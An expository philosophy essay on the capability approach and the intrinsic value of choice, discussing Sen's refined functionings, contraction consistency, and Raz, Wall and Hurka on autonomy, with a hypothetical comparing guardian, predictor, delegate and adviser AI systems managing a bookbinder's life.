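# The capability approach and the intrinsic value of choosing for oneself

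## What the capability approach measures, and the question about choice

The capability approach judges how well people fare by what they are able to do and to be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in a 1979 lecture as an alternative to judging by people's income and goods, or by their happiness or satisfaction. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it. Her theory lists central capabilities that, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, national constitutions should guarantee to everyone up to a threshold. Other scholars use the approach to measure poverty, design welfare policy or compare the progress of countries. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, reduces this work to two questions: which activities are genuinely open to people, and what sort of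 person can each of them become?

In Sen's vocabulary, a functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, having friends, or taking part in the life of her town. Her capability set contains every combination of functionings that she could achieve, from which she can choose one. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, represents each combination as an n-tuple, a list with one entry for each functioning, and the capability set as the set of lists she can choose from.

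A capability set has to contain combinations because a person may be able to do each of two things but not both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a poor single parent in a country with few social services. She could take a job, with long hours and a long commute, that would pay for proper food, or she could stay at home and give her children the care they need. Her capability set includes a life with the job and a life with the care, but no life with both. The opportunities also have to be real. A woman with a legal right to vote lacks the capability to vote if the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no way to get there. So does a woman who lives next door to the station but would risk a beating for voting there.

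### Why income is a poor guide

Two people own identical bicycles, but one of them is disabled and can't use hers to get around. Sen uses this case to argue that goods matter for what people can do with them, which varies widely from person to person. The degree to which a person can turn a resource into a functioning is usually called a *conversion factor*. Some conversion factors belong to the person, such as her health or whether anyone taught her to ride as a child. Others come from her society, where people may disapprove of women cycling, or from her surroundings, which may lack decent roads.

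The same is true of food. Sen's *The Standard of Living*, a pair of lectures from March 1985, compares two poor people. One has a higher income and eats more, but is more undernourished because he has a faster metabolism and a parasite. Sen thinks the richer one clearly can't have the higher standard of living. He also borrows an example from Adam Smith. A person needs better clothes to appear in public without shame in a rich country than in a poor one, so the same capability can cost more where incomes are higher.

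How closely income tracks functionings is an empirical question. Robeyns cites a 1997 study by Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi, who used a Chilean household survey to test whether income identifies the people who fall short in health, schooling and child nutrition. On its own, income was not a significant determinant of these shortfalls. Income and functionings can also diverge between countries. In the 1984 figures that Sen reproduces, South Africa had a national product of $2,340 per person and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 per person and a life expectancy of 70. Sen chose Sri Lanka because public food distribution and health care had lengthened lives there, so the comparison shows that a country with a much lower income can have a longer life expectancy, but not how often this happens.

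### Why happiness and desire are incomplete

Sen does not think the remedy is to ask how people feel about their lives, or whether they get what they want. Economists use the word "utility" for both, but Sen has separate objections to each.

Sen grants that happiness is valuable but objects to making it the only measure. He describes a person who is poor, ill, exploited and overworked, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content with his lot. Measured only by happiness, this person is doing well, which Sen finds impossible to believe. More generally, he argues that being happy is different from judging what is worth having. A person can say, without confusion, that she still values something she never got and has learnt to be happy without it.

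Desire looks like a more promising measure because people often want what they judge to be good, but they usually want things because they value them. "I want it because I value it" makes sense as a reply, whereas "I value it because I want it" explains little. Sen allows exceptions, such as satisfying one's curiosity, where the wanting is part of the activity. Hardship can also lead people with little hope to stop wanting what they don't expect to get, which the literature calls adaptive preference. A measure of satisfied desires would therefore overstate how well their lives are going. Sen still treats desires as evidence of what people value, and his objection is strongest when someone uses them to compare one person's life with another's.

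Utilitarians, who judge acts and policies by the utility they produce, sometimes object that it is paternalistic to set aside a person's own happiness or desires. Sen replies that her considered evaluation of her life is distinct from both. She may be content and still judge that she is doing badly, and the charge of paternalism applies only to someone who overrides that judgement.

Measuring happiness would give us a single scale, which functionings lack. Health, literacy and company are different things, and a person may gain in one and lose in another. Sen doesn't think that an assessment needs exact weights for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of four people who value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. They will still agree that one unit of literacy with two of health is better than two of literacy with one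 of health. If *w* is the weight on literacy, *w* + 2 is larger than 2*w* + 1 whenever *w* is below 1. Sen is happy to leave other comparisons unsettled.

### Well-being and agency, freedom and achievement

Economists also use "utility" in a third sense, in which whatever a person chooses counts as better for her. Sen thinks this confuses choosing with benefiting. People do things for national pride, for the glory of a football team or for the sake of a great-aunt, and these choices may have little to do with their own well-being.

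Sen therefore separates two ways of looking at a person. Well-being is how well her own life goes for her. Agency is her pursuit of whatever goals she has reason to hold, including goals other than her own well-being. In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, Sen argues that neither can be reduced to the other. Helping a friend may improve the helper's own life because the friend's misery was making her miserable too, in which case the help counts under well-being as well as agency. If helping leaves her worse off overall, it counts only under agency.

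A second distinction, between achievement and freedom, separates what a person attains from what she is able to attain. Combined with the distinction between well-being and agency, it yields four notions. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a person gives up a promising career to fight for global justice, can illustrate all four. Her *well-being achievement* is how well her life actually goes, which is worse than it might have been because she makes dangerous journeys and has no steady income. Her *well-being freedom* includes the comfortable life her career would have given her, even though she turned it down. Her *agency freedom* is her ability to take up the cause. If the campaign succeeds, that is an *agency achievement*, even if it cost her her life.

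Functionings relate to well-being achievement, and the capability set measures well-being freedom. These definitions don't settle whether a person's well-being falls when her freedom shrinks but everything she achieves stays the same.

### Choice as a means and choice as an end

Something has instrumental value if it is valuable for what it leads to, and intrinsic value if it is valuable in itself. Money is the standard example of something with instrumental value. Health plausibly has both kinds, since being healthy is good in itself and also helps a person do other things.

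Some thinkers value freedom for its results and others value it for its own sake, and Sen points out that they don't divide along party lines. The free-market economist Milton Friedman praised freedom mainly because it is productive. So did the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who justified individual freedoms within a planned economy by the income and utility that the system would generate. James Buchanan on the right and Karl Marx on the left valued freedom apart from what it produces. A person can value freedom in both ways, as Sen does. He credits India's free press and opposition parties with helping to prevent famine after independence in 1947, because no government could ignore reports of starvation and expect to survive the next election, but he thinks political liberty would matter even without that benefit.

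The intrinsic value of choice is hard to tell apart from its instrumental value, because a person who loses options usually ends up with something worse. Sen constructs a case where this doesn't happen. A person can live in way A, B, C or D, and she chooses A. Then B, C and D become unavailable, but A stays open to her and she goes on living as before. Sen asks whether she is worse off.

One reply is that nothing has changed for her, since she would choose A anyway. Sen claims only that it is "not absurd to argue" that she has lost something. He puts the case in terms of her standard of living, meaning the part of her well-being that comes from her own life, which excludes, for instance, her grief at another person's misfortune. The case isolates the intrinsic value of choice only if we also suppose that she would never have wanted to switch and that losing the alternatives has no other effect,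 such as making her anxious or resentful.

Textbook consumer theory represents a shopper's opportunities by a budget set, all the bundles of goods she can afford, and values the set by the bundle she picks. On this theory, she would be exactly as well off if every other bundle were taken away. The same reasoning applies to any option set, meaning any collection of alternatives open to a person. Let *v*(*x*) be the value to her of the option *x*, and *V*(*S*) the value to her of having the option set *S*. *Elementary evaluation* sets *V*(*S*) equal to the value of one member of *S*, usually the one she chooses or the best one. Suppose she can live in four ways, A, B, C and D, and A is both her choice and the best. Then *V*({A, B, C, D}) = *v*(A) = *V*({A}), so losing B, C and D does not make her worse off. But if freedom has intrinsic value for her, *V*({A, B, C, D}) can be larger than *V*({A}),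 even though she lives in way A in both cases.

Sen warns against confusing three questions here: how much freedom she has, whether losing some of it harms her well-being, and how much weight the loss should have in judging whether a society is good or an action right. Her freedom has fallen because she can no longer lead three lives that were once open to her, even though she didn't want them. An economist who treats the smaller set as no loss may be right about her interests, but he can't establish that by claiming that her freedom is unchanged.

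### The same life under four arrangements

People rarely lose their other options while the best one stays unchanged, but an AI system that ran someone's affairs well enough could bring about something close to this. Suppose an AI is involved in most of the decisions in the daily life of Hanna, a bookbinder in her fifties, such as what she eats, when she sees a doctor, which friends she meets, which commissions she takes on and how she spends her evenings. The system could stand in at least four relations to her.

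A *guardian* AI decides by its own view of what is good for Hanna, without asking her, and she cannot overrule it. A *predictor* AI doesn't ask her either, but it does what she would have chosen. If she would have chosen to give up bookbinding and teach, it arranges for her to teach, whereas the guardian would do so only if it judged the change good for her. A *delegate* AI decides because she has given it permission, which she can withdraw at any time. An *adviser* AI recommends, and Hanna decides.

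Now suppose that her health, company, work and leisure are the same under all four arrangements. For this to be so, the guardian's view of her good has to match what she would have chosen, the delegate has to reach the same decisions, and the adviser has to recommend them and she has to accept the advice. Her elementary functionings, the things she does and is when described without mention of the alternatives, are then equal. Whether a fuller description of her life would also come out equal is disputed. The arrangements differ in her own part in bringing the life about, and in what would happen if she wanted a different one.

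Philosophers and economists have explained the importance of choice in four ways that bear on Hanna's case. Sen holds that choosing is part of well-being, and he develops this idea through the "refined" functioning, which describes what a person does together with what she could have done instead. A second view is that a good life must be self-directed, so even an excellent life lacks something essential if the person living it did not shape it. A third is that people are owed choice whether or not it makes their lives better, so taking it away can wrong a person without harming her. A fourth is that choice matters only for its results, so Hanna has lost nothing if the results are the same, including the effects on her feelings and her future.

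## Sen's argument that choosing is part of well-being

Sen cannot show that Hanna is worse off under the guardian AI just by pointing out that she has fewer options. In a passage of *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) that appears in *Sen on well-being* (2011), he separates a person's well-being from her advantage, which is the real opportunities she has compared with other people. Someone with excellent opportunities may bungle them, or may give up her own well-being for a cause. It is easy to see how a smaller capability set could reduce a person's advantage, but harder to see how it could lower her well-being, because that depends on her functionings, and Hanna's elementary functionings are the same under all four arrangements. Sen therefore tries to count choosing as a functioning.

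The idea appears throughout Sen's work of the 1980s, from the Dewey Lectures to *Freedom of Choice*. In *Capability and Well Being*, Sen (1993) again connects the assessment of a person's well-being with the combinations of functionings open to her.

### Valuing a set by one of its members

The economist Erik Schokkaert sets out the mathematical version of Sen's theory in *The capabilities approach*. A person starts with a bundle of goods, *x*. A function *c* gives the properties of those goods, such as the calories and protein in her food. Another function, *f*, which differs from person to person, gives what she manages to do or be with goods that have those properties. These are her functionings, *b* = *f*(*c*(*x*)). She can usually choose among several bundles, which form a set *X*, and among several ways of using them, which form a set *F*. Her capability set contains every *b* she can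 reach by choosing some *x* from *X* and some *f* from *F*.

She can lose the option of eating well through a change in either *X* or *F*. If she has no money for food, *X* no longer contains any. If she has a full pantry but an illness prevents her from swallowing, *F* no longer contains any way of turning food into nourishment.

Elementary evaluation values a capability set by one of its members, either the life the person chose or the best one available. The two versions give different results for the woman who gave up a promising career to campaign for global justice. If the chosen life sets the value, her capability set is worth only as much as that hard and dangerous life, and she would lose nothing if the comfortable one disappeared. If the life that is best for her own well-being sets the value, she would lose something, because that life is the comfortable one. Using the best life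 therefore gives a sensible result for people who bungle or sacrifice their opportunities. On both versions, however, the other options add nothing to the set's value.

Schokkaert points out a problem with using these values to compare people's freedom. Suppose *a* is the best life in one set, *b* is the best life in another, and *a* is slightly better than *b*. Then the set with *a* ranks higher, even if *a* is its only member. A person with no choice could therefore count as freer than a person with hundreds of good lives open to her. Sen accepts that elementary evaluation doesn't do justice to the idea of freedom.

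The logician Rohit Parikh (2025) still uses this method in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, where he defines the value of a person's capabilities as the highest value she can reach by using them. If a city adds a bus line, a resident's gain is the highest value she can reach with the bus minus the highest she could reach without it. Someone who lives too far from an ice cream shop to walk there gains from the new line. By this formula, a neighbour who drives everywhere and would never take the bus gains nothing, although she now has another way to travel. Parikh writes that a larger capability set raises a person's value, but by his formula this happens only if the new capability lets her reach a higher value than she could before.

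The neighbour may gain nothing. But elementary evaluation values a set of options by only one of them, so it implies that every other option adds nothing, whether that option is a bus she would never take or the freedom to leave her church. Sen thinks this conclusion needs an argument.

### Choosing as a functioning

One way to account for the loss is to count choosing among the things a person does. Sen traces this idea to Aristotle, who held that other animals can act voluntarily but only human beings choose. If choosing is a valuable activity, it belongs on the list of functionings, along with being well nourished and having friends.

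In the Tanner Lectures, Sen compares two starving people, a woman too poor to buy food and a man who refuses food because of his religion. Suppose they are equally undernourished. A list of functionings that mentions only nourishment has the same entry for both. If we add an entry for exercising choice over what one eats, as Schokkaert suggests, the lists differ, because the man has this functioning and the woman lacks it.

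This also changes the case in which a person lives in way A and then loses the options B, C and D. With choosing on the list, she used to have the combination "A, and choosing how to live", and now she can have A only without the choosing. An economist could still value her capability set by the combination she ends up with, and would now find a loss if he gives choosing some weight.

Sen says that if choosing is part of well-being, both the existence and the extent of choice would matter, which suggests that people can have this part of well-being in degrees. The extent of choice is hard to measure, because counting the options ignores how good they are.

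### Describing an act by its alternatives

The other way is to leave the list as it is and describe each functioning more fully. Choosing *x* when other things are available is different from doing *x* whatever the alternatives. Sen observes that ordinary language sometimes marks this difference, since to fast is to go without food when one could eat. He calls a functioning that includes the alternatives a refined functioning, and writes *x*/*S* for choosing *x* from the set *S*. If *S* shrinks to *T* and the person still does *x*, her refined functioning changes from *x*/*S* to *x*/*T*.

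| | The poor woman | The religious man |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary functioning | not eating | not eating |
| With choosing as a separate functioning | not eating, and not choosing whether to eat | not eating, and choosing whether to eat |
| Refined functioning | not eating / {not eating} | not eating / {not eating, eating} |

Refinement lets us value a capability set by its chosen member again. Let *u* be the value of a refined functioning, so that the capability set of a person who chooses *x* from *S* is worth *V*(*S*) = *u*(*x*/*S*). Suppose that *u*(A/{A, B, C, D}) is 10 and *u*(A/{A}) is 9. If she chooses A in both cases, losing the options B, C and D lowers the value of her set from 10 to 9, even though we still look only at what she does. If we valued A without reference to the alternatives, the value would be the same in both cases.

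Under the guardian AI, Hanna's life is *x*/{*x*}, because no other life can come about. Under the adviser AI, it is *x*/*S*, where *S* contains all the lives she could have chosen instead. The notation doesn't determine how to write her life under the predictor AI, which would have brought about a different life if she would have chosen one. The answer depends on whether a life counts as open to her when someone else would have to select it.

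Sen regards the difference between his two methods as largely formal. This is right if the value of choosing may depend on what the person chooses, but not if choosing adds the same amount whatever they choose, so that *V*(*S*) = *v*(*x*) + *k*(*S*), where *k*(*S*) is the value of having chosen *x* from *S*. On that formula, the option of eating improves the life of someone who goes without food by as much as the option of going without food improves the life of someone who eats. Refinement allows these amounts to differ. Being able to eat can make a great difference to the value of not eating, while being able to skip dinner adds little to the value of having it.

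### Choices that look inconsistent

Refinement has consequences for the theory of rational choice. Economists commonly assume that removing options a person rejected should not change her choice. If she chooses *x* from a set *S*, she should also choose *x* from any subset *T* of *S* that contains *x*. This assumption has several names, including contraction consistency and Property α.

Suppose a devout woman visits her sister on a holy day. Her sister offers her a full meal or a small bowl of soup, and the woman takes nothing. On a later holy day her sister has little money and can offer only the soup, and this time the woman takes it. Her choices violate contraction consistency, because removing the full meal from her options changed her choice from nothing to soup.

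Her behaviour makes sense if she wants to fast. Let *S* contain three options, the full meal, the soup and eating nothing, and let *T* contain only the last two. Her values might be as follows.

| | From *S* | From *T* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full meal | 8 | not available |
| Soup | 5 | 4 |
| Nothing | 10 | 2 |

She picks the highest number in each column. Her choices look inconsistent if we treat "nothing" as the same option on both visits. Going without food is an act of devotion when the table is well stocked, but when there is hardly any food, it is closer to ordinary hunger and worth less to her. Sen writes that "self-denial is not possible when there is nothing to sacrifice."

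The drawback of this explanation is that once we refine the options, the woman can't violate contraction consistency. The condition applies only if the option she chose from the larger set is still available in the smaller one. But every option in the smaller set *T* has the form *y*/*T*, so nothing/*S* can't be among them. Sen accepts that the condition then "demands nothing at all". If every change of menu creates new options, the theory can accommodate any pattern of choices across menus. Our reason for believing that the woman is fasting has to come from what we know about fasting and about her, because the formal theory would have fitted equally well if she had taken the soup on the first visit and nothing on the second.

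Contraction consistency can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the chooser's well-being. Sen imagines that he prefers *The Times* to other newspapers and to reading no paper. If the government banned people from reading any other paper, he might choose one of the banned papers, or read none if he couldn't get one. The ban gives him a reason to protest, and he could act on it even if the protest made his life worse. So the example is good evidence that unchosen options affect what people have reason to do, but weak evidence that they affect how well people's lives go.

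### How strongly Sen holds the claim

Sen's language is more guarded than the term "intrinsic value" might suggest. In the Tanner Lectures, he says that assessing the standard of living by functionings rather than capabilities is "to a great extent, right" but "not fully right". He gives "special importance" to the life a person actually leads and only "some value" to having other lives available. He calls it only "not absurd" to see a loss when options B, C and D disappear. In *Freedom of Choice* he makes the same point conditionally, saying that the person's advantage has fallen if freedom to choose has intrinsic importance.

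He is firmer about two narrower matters. According to Sen, losing the opportunity to eat freely is a substantive loss even for someone who chooses to fast, and people can lose freedom while doing exactly what they would have chosen. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, he describes Natasha, whom the authorities order to go out for the evening when she would have gone out anyway. He sees a clear violation of her freedom. But he is talking about the process by which she comes to go out, and a violation of her freedom need not reduce her well-being.

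None of this establishes how large the loss is. An economist could agree that losing unchosen options lowers a person's standard of living and still think the reduction is almost always tiny. Sen himself thinks the formal question of how to represent choice is "perhaps not ultimately very important". He mainly wants us to accept freedom as one of the conditions of a person's life.

### What fasting proves

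Fasting and starving are different acts, but that alone doesn't show that choice has value. Any two situations differ, and many of the differences don't matter. To show that choice has value, we need a reason to think that having alternatives makes a person better off.

The religious man is probably better off than the poor woman, but he would be even if choice had no intrinsic value. He can eat tomorrow if he changes his mind, which is an instrumental benefit of having food. His hunger also has a purpose that gives it meaning, and he is presumably less frightened. The example has to exclude these differences. Suppose a man keeps a fast at home, content and untempted, and doesn't know that thieves emptied his pantry that morning. He does and feels exactly what he would have with a full pantry. On Sen's description, he was fasting before the theft and merely not eating after it. If the option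 to eat is part of his well-being, his day went worse than he thinks. That seems strange if we care about how the day felt to him, but less strange if he cares about having made a real sacrifice, because he hasn't made one.

The loss may not be a loss of well-being at all. If guards stop bringing food to a prisoner on hunger strike, he eats no less than before, but he can no longer refuse to eat, and his hunger loses its force as a protest. He has lost a way of helping his cause, which Sen's distinction classes as a loss of agency freedom. His well-being may have fallen too, but the ruined protest doesn't show that it has. The religious case is a better example for Sen because the practice is part of the man's own life, and Sen counts what belongs to a person's own life towards her standard of living. But if the man fasts only to please God, with no thought of his own good, the value of his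 fast may also fall under agency.

The comparison is persuasive partly because it combines the question of who is better off with the question of whom we should help. Schokkaert uses it to show that the two people's situations are not equivalent from an egalitarian point of view, since one is undernourished because she is deprived and the other is wealthy and has decided to fast. A government with limited food should give it to the woman, but this would be true even if choice did nothing for the man's well-being, because he already has food. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from the same pair that evaluation must consider both actual achievements and effective freedom. That is a good conclusion, but we may need to consider both when deciding what people owe one another and not when measuring how well they live.

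Having alternatives can also make things worse. A father with two sick children and one dose of medicine might wish that a doctor would decide for him. His refined functioning is giving the medicine to one child when he could have given it to the other. This differs from a version in which he has no say, and it may be worse. Refinement lets us treat choice as valuable, but it also lets us treat a particular choice as a burden.

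Sen is arguing against an economist who holds that unchosen options never matter in themselves. One good counterexample, such as fasting, refutes that, so Sen doesn't need to show that choice is always valuable. He says that other examples are easy to find, and we can think of some. Forgiving someone requires that one could have held the injury against him. A present differs from a payment that the giver couldn't refuse to make. In each case, the alternative is part of what makes the act worth doing. But some functionings, such as being free of malaria, seem equally good whether or not the person could have chosen otherwise. The examples therefore support the claim that choice contributes to the value of some functionings, but they leave open whether choosing has value across a whole life. For Hanna, this might mean that the guardian AI damages her friendships by selecting her friends, but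 does no comparable damage by keeping her blood pressure down.

### Options that don't matter

The notation *x*/*S* includes the whole set *S*, however trivial some of its members are. Suppose a shop near Hanna stops selling one of its forty breakfast cereals. Her capability set consists of whole combinations of functionings, so if eating that cereal counts as a functioning, she has lost every combination that included it. On a strict reading, each of her functionings, including being in good health and having friends, is now a different refined functioning, which looks absurd.

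Different descriptions can have the same value. For example, *u*(*x*/*S*) can equal *u*(*x*/*T*) when *T* lacks only a cereal that she never ate. Refinement allows unchosen options to matter, but doesn't require that all of them do. This answers the charge of absurdity, but it also means that refinement alone doesn't determine which options matter. That depends on *u*, which somebody has to specify.

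A simpler refinement would mention only the alternatives that bear on the act. To fast, a person has to be able to eat properly, and it makes no difference whether she could choose from forty cereals or thirty-nine. So we could replace *S* with a short statement about *S*, such as "when she could have eaten a proper meal". Contraction consistency would then regain some of its force. If a woman takes nothing when she could have a meal of rice or bread, and then eats the rice when the bread runs out, her wish to fast doesn't explain the change, because she could still have fasted. We would have to look for another explanation or conclude that she was inconsistent.

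Someone still has to judge which alternatives bear on which acts. Sen accepts a similar burden for functionings in general. He notes that we can describe and subdivide a person's activities in endless ways, so listing functionings already involves deciding what is valuable. He also says that the extent of a person's freedom depends on how good the alternatives are as well as how many there are. An opponent can reply that if we include the option of eating in our description of the fast because we think it matters, we can't cite the description as evidence that it matters. This seems right. Refinement makes the view that choice is part of well-being coherent and precise, but the reasons for believing it have to come from cases such as fasting and forgiving.

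### Counting choice once

Suppose living in way A is worth 9 to someone, and having chosen it from four good ways of living adds 1. If we treat choosing as a separate functioning, we get 9 + 1 = 10. If we use refinement, we get *u*(A/{A, B, C, D}) = 10. But if we value the refined functioning at 10 and then add another 1 because her capability set is large, we get 11 and have counted the value of choosing twice. This error is easy to make because an assessor who has already measured a person's capability set may want to include it beside the refined functionings.

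Sen avoids the error by presenting the two methods as alternative ways to represent the same fact. We still have good reasons to record the set separately. We may want to know what the woman who gave up her career could have had, or how much help the religious man is entitled to. These are different questions from how well their lives are going, and we can answer each without adding the answers together.

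A related worry is that refinement never ends. Once A/*S* is a functioning, it has the alternatives B/*S*, C/*S* and D/*S*. We could put all four in a new set *S*′, describe what the person does as (A/*S*)/*S*′, and then do the same again. Sen notices that we can ask about the alternatives to refined functionings, but says that we have already taken the alternatives into account by then. We can make his reply more exact by noting that *S*′ has one member for each member of *S*, so anyone who knows *S* can write down *S*′. Refining a second time adds no information, so it gives us no reason to add any value.

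### Whether we still need capability sets

If a refined functioning contains everything that matters about choice, we might not need capability sets. The economist Marc Fleurbaey, in *Capabilities, Functionings and Refined Functionings* (2006), argues for assessing people by refined functionings instead of by capabilities alone. Supporters of the capability approach often say it is more comprehensive than an approach based on achievements, because it takes account of freedom and contains at least as much information. Fleurbaey disputes the claim about information.

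Suppose two neighbours have identical capability sets, including access to the same good clinic. One goes for treatment when she finds a lump. The other ignores his until it is too late. If we know only their capability sets, we can't tell which of them is dying. Fleurbaey treats the refined functioning as a pair (*x*, *S*), where *x* is what the person achieves and *S* is the set of what she could have achieved. The neighbours have the same *S* but a different *x*. If we know the pair, we know the set, but we can't work out what the person did from the set alone unless we also know how she chooses.

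The argument implies that we don't need to evaluate capability sets separately, but we still need information about them, because *S* is half of the pair. To find out whether someone is fasting, we have to find out whether she could have eaten. Fleurbaey rejects judging people by *S* alone.

A defender of that practice can answer that public institutions only owe people access to a clinic, and that officials who judged their success by how many people got treatment would have a reason to push patients into it. But recording that a man died of a treatable illness doesn't commit anyone to forcing treatment on him, and it would be odd to say that his life went as well as his neighbour's just because their opportunities were the same. What people achieve can also be evidence of what they are able to achieve. Sen uses life expectancy in this way. It measures how long people live, but since nearly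 everyone who can live longer does so, it is also a good indicator of how long they are free to live. If many people stay away from the clinic, they may be unable to afford the bus fare or afraid of the staff, in which case their capability sets were smaller than we thought.

Fleurbaey's position on well-being is close to Sen's, since Sen gives more weight to the life a person actually leads than to the lives she turned down. Both disagree with anyone who thinks a fair assessment should consider only opportunities.

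Functionings and capabilities also affect each other over time. Some functionings are preconditions of having capabilities. The effect can be direct, as when learning to read lets a person do all the things that require reading. It can also pass through her state of mind. Depression or constant negative thoughts can close off options she would otherwise have, and being healthy, fed and in company helps to prevent them. These functionings are good in themselves and also produce later freedom, so even someone who cared only about freedom would have a reason to make sure everyone starts with health and education. This is a reason to be careful with the example of the poor woman and the religious man, since hunger weakens both of them and, if it lasts long enough, will reduce what they can choose to do afterwards. It also complicates the case against guardians, since a parent who makes a reluctant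 child eat and go to school restricts the child's choices now but gives her more choices as an adult.

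## The view that a good life must be directed by the person living it

For Sen, choosing is one of the things that can make a life go well. Other philosophers begin with the life as a whole and hold that, other things being equal, it goes better if the person living it has directed it. They call this self-direction autonomy. John Stuart Mill claimed in *On Liberty* that a person's own way of laying out his life is the best because it is his own. Steven Wall defends a more modest view in *Autonomy and Options*. He treats autonomy as an objective good, meaning that it improves a person's life whether or not she cares about it. Most people don't set out to be autonomous. They want to run a bakery or raise children, and they become autonomous, if they do, through how they pursue those aims.

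Wall asks how autonomy benefits the person who has it. On his account, options matter because people cannot direct their own lives without them. He sets aside the common view that a doctor owes it to a patient to respect her refusal of treatment, even if the treatment would be best for her.

### Raz's conditions

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, gave the most influential version of this view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He compares an autonomous person to the author of her life, though only a part author, since nobody controls everything that happens to her. She needs the mental abilities to form and carry out fairly complex plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others. The legal scholar James Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, notes that these conditions give a person only the capacity for autonomy, and that living autonomously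 is an achievement that requires using it.

Raz uses two examples to explain what makes a range of options adequate. A man falls into a pit and stays there for the rest of his life. He has enough food and doesn't suffer once he gets used to the place, but he can decide only things like whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly. She makes decisions of the greatest importance all day, but she can never think about anything except staying alive.

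Neither the man nor the woman in Raz's examples leads an autonomous life, and more options of the kind they already have, such as fifty kinds of food for him or ten new hiding places for her, wouldn't help. He needs options that would make a difference to the course of his life, and she needs some that don't put her life at risk. Raz also requires the options to be varied. Someone choosing among a hundred identical houses has less of a choice than someone choosing between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs.

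Raz's general test for an adequate range of options is whether it lets a person use, throughout her life, the capacities that humans have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, imagining, feeling affection and thinking, and also lets her leave some of them undeveloped. Wall doubts that this test is demanding enough. The Old Order Amish, a religious community that lives apart from much of modern society, offer their members all of these activities, but he doesn't think they offer an adequate range of options.

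The test also leaves out what a person has already done with her life. Wall describes a man who has organised his life around a family farm, which the market then drives out of business. The jobs still open to him might be enough for a school leaver but may not be enough for him, because he needed the farm to go on with the life he had chosen. Wall calls options like the farm *vital*. An extra option can also do harm. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast because he knew he couldn't otherwise hear the sirens and keep to his course, and someone trying to carry out her own plans may have similar reasons to avoid a casino.

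Independence is a separate condition because someone can interfere with a person's choice without removing any of her options, as a manipulator does by changing how she decides. Raz thinks that independence concerns the proper relations between people, so he would distinguish a storm that prevents a journey from an official who forbids it. Wall asks why the difference should matter to the traveller's autonomy, since she loses the same journey either way. He answers that unjustified interference can spoil the options that remain, because she now pursues them in someone else's shadow. He thinks this effect is large if the interference comes from a husband or an employer, and tiny if it comes from the government of a large modern state.

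Raz thinks that people in a society that expects them to choose their own work, home and partner can prosper only if they live autonomously. He doesn't claim that every good life in history has been autonomous. On his view, a farmer's daughter in a village where everyone inherits an occupation might live well without autonomy.

### Whether losing a bad option is a loss

According to Raz, "autonomy is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good." He compares a murderer whose crime follows from a career he chose autonomously with one who gives in momentarily to the prospect of an easy gain. If autonomy were good whatever a person did with it, the first murderer's autonomy would count in his favour, but Raz thinks he is the worse of the two.

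Raz infers that the only options an autonomous life requires are morally acceptable ones. If a town's dog-fighting ring closes, the residents lose an option, but their lives are no less autonomous in any way that matters, provided they still have enough good things to do. But a government that suppresses bad pursuits by threatening people with prison violates their independence, and if it imprisons them, it also takes away most of their good options.

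The murderer example shows that there may be no value in *taking* a bad option, but it doesn't follow that there is none in *having* it. Suppose one bookkeeper could steal from her firm without anyone noticing, and doesn't, while another uses software that makes theft impossible. The firm may prefer the software, but the first bookkeeper has stayed honest by her own decision, and that is part of how she has lived. Wall accepts a limited version of this point, that deliberately rejecting the one bad option among good ones may add to a person's autonomy. He doesn't think we should therefore supply bad options, because people always have chances to choose badly, and once they have plenty of good options, extra worthless ones add nothing.

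*Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, a chapter on Raz's book, goes further and concludes that he overstates both his claim about pursuing the good and his claim about bad options. Wall's most telling example is the philosopher Bernard Williams's famous case of the painter Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Wall thinks this is immoral, but that the chance to do it could still make Gauguin's life better, because a person can pursue something good in a bad way. Gauguin has an interest in the option but no claim on anyone to provide it. If that is right, closing off an immoral option can leave a person worse off without wronging him.

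Raz's argument about bad options applies only to those that are worthless or wrong. It doesn't support removing decent options because someone has found a better one. Raz holds that there are many good lives, and that they contain different kinds of value which we often can't rank. A life of research and a life of political action can both be excellent, and a person who picks one need not have made a mistake about the other. If Hanna's guardian AI closes off teaching because bookbinding is better for her, it relies on a ranking that may not exist. Even if the ranking exists, teaching is a good option, so Raz's argument doesn't apply to it.

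### Responsibility for what one rejects

Thomas Hurka, a philosopher who also counts autonomy as part of a good life, explains its value differently in "Why Value Autonomy?" (1987). Suppose a woman chooses life A from ten possible lives, while a man has only A available. Both may be responsible for living A, but only she is responsible for not living the other nine, because he never had them available. Hurka thinks it is good in itself for a person to determine what happens by her own intentions, and the woman has determined more than the man has. In his later book *Perfectionism*, in a passage that Wall quotes, Hurka describes the autonomous agent as "more widely active and practically efficacious".

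One might object that choosing A and rejecting B are the same act, so Hurka counts it twice. He has a good reply, which is that the woman missed out on B because of her decision, while the man with one option would have missed out on it whatever he decided.

Unlike Raz, Hurka can explain why it matters that a person could have taken a bad option. The honest bookkeeper is responsible for the money still being there. But if every rejected option adds to what a person has determined, his argument seems to imply that she would be better off with a shop full of broken radios to refuse. Sen gives the example of a second car much like the one already on offer, but with a defective gearbox. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2019) turns the idea behind this example into a general condition in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*. A new option doesn't increase the intrinsic value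 of a person's freedom of choice if any rational person would have to prefer some already available option to it. For example, someone who can get an insurance policy for free gains nothing from also being able to pay for it.

Hurka could answer that rejecting the broken car is a real but trivial exercise of agency. But if responsibility is all that counts, it is hard to see why it is trivial, because the buyer is as responsible for leaving the car at the dealer's as the bookkeeper is for leaving the money in the till. The difference is that the money had some attraction, and rejecting an option seems to add to a life when the option had some. This is closer to Raz's idea of choice among different kinds of value than to a count of the options a person has rejected.

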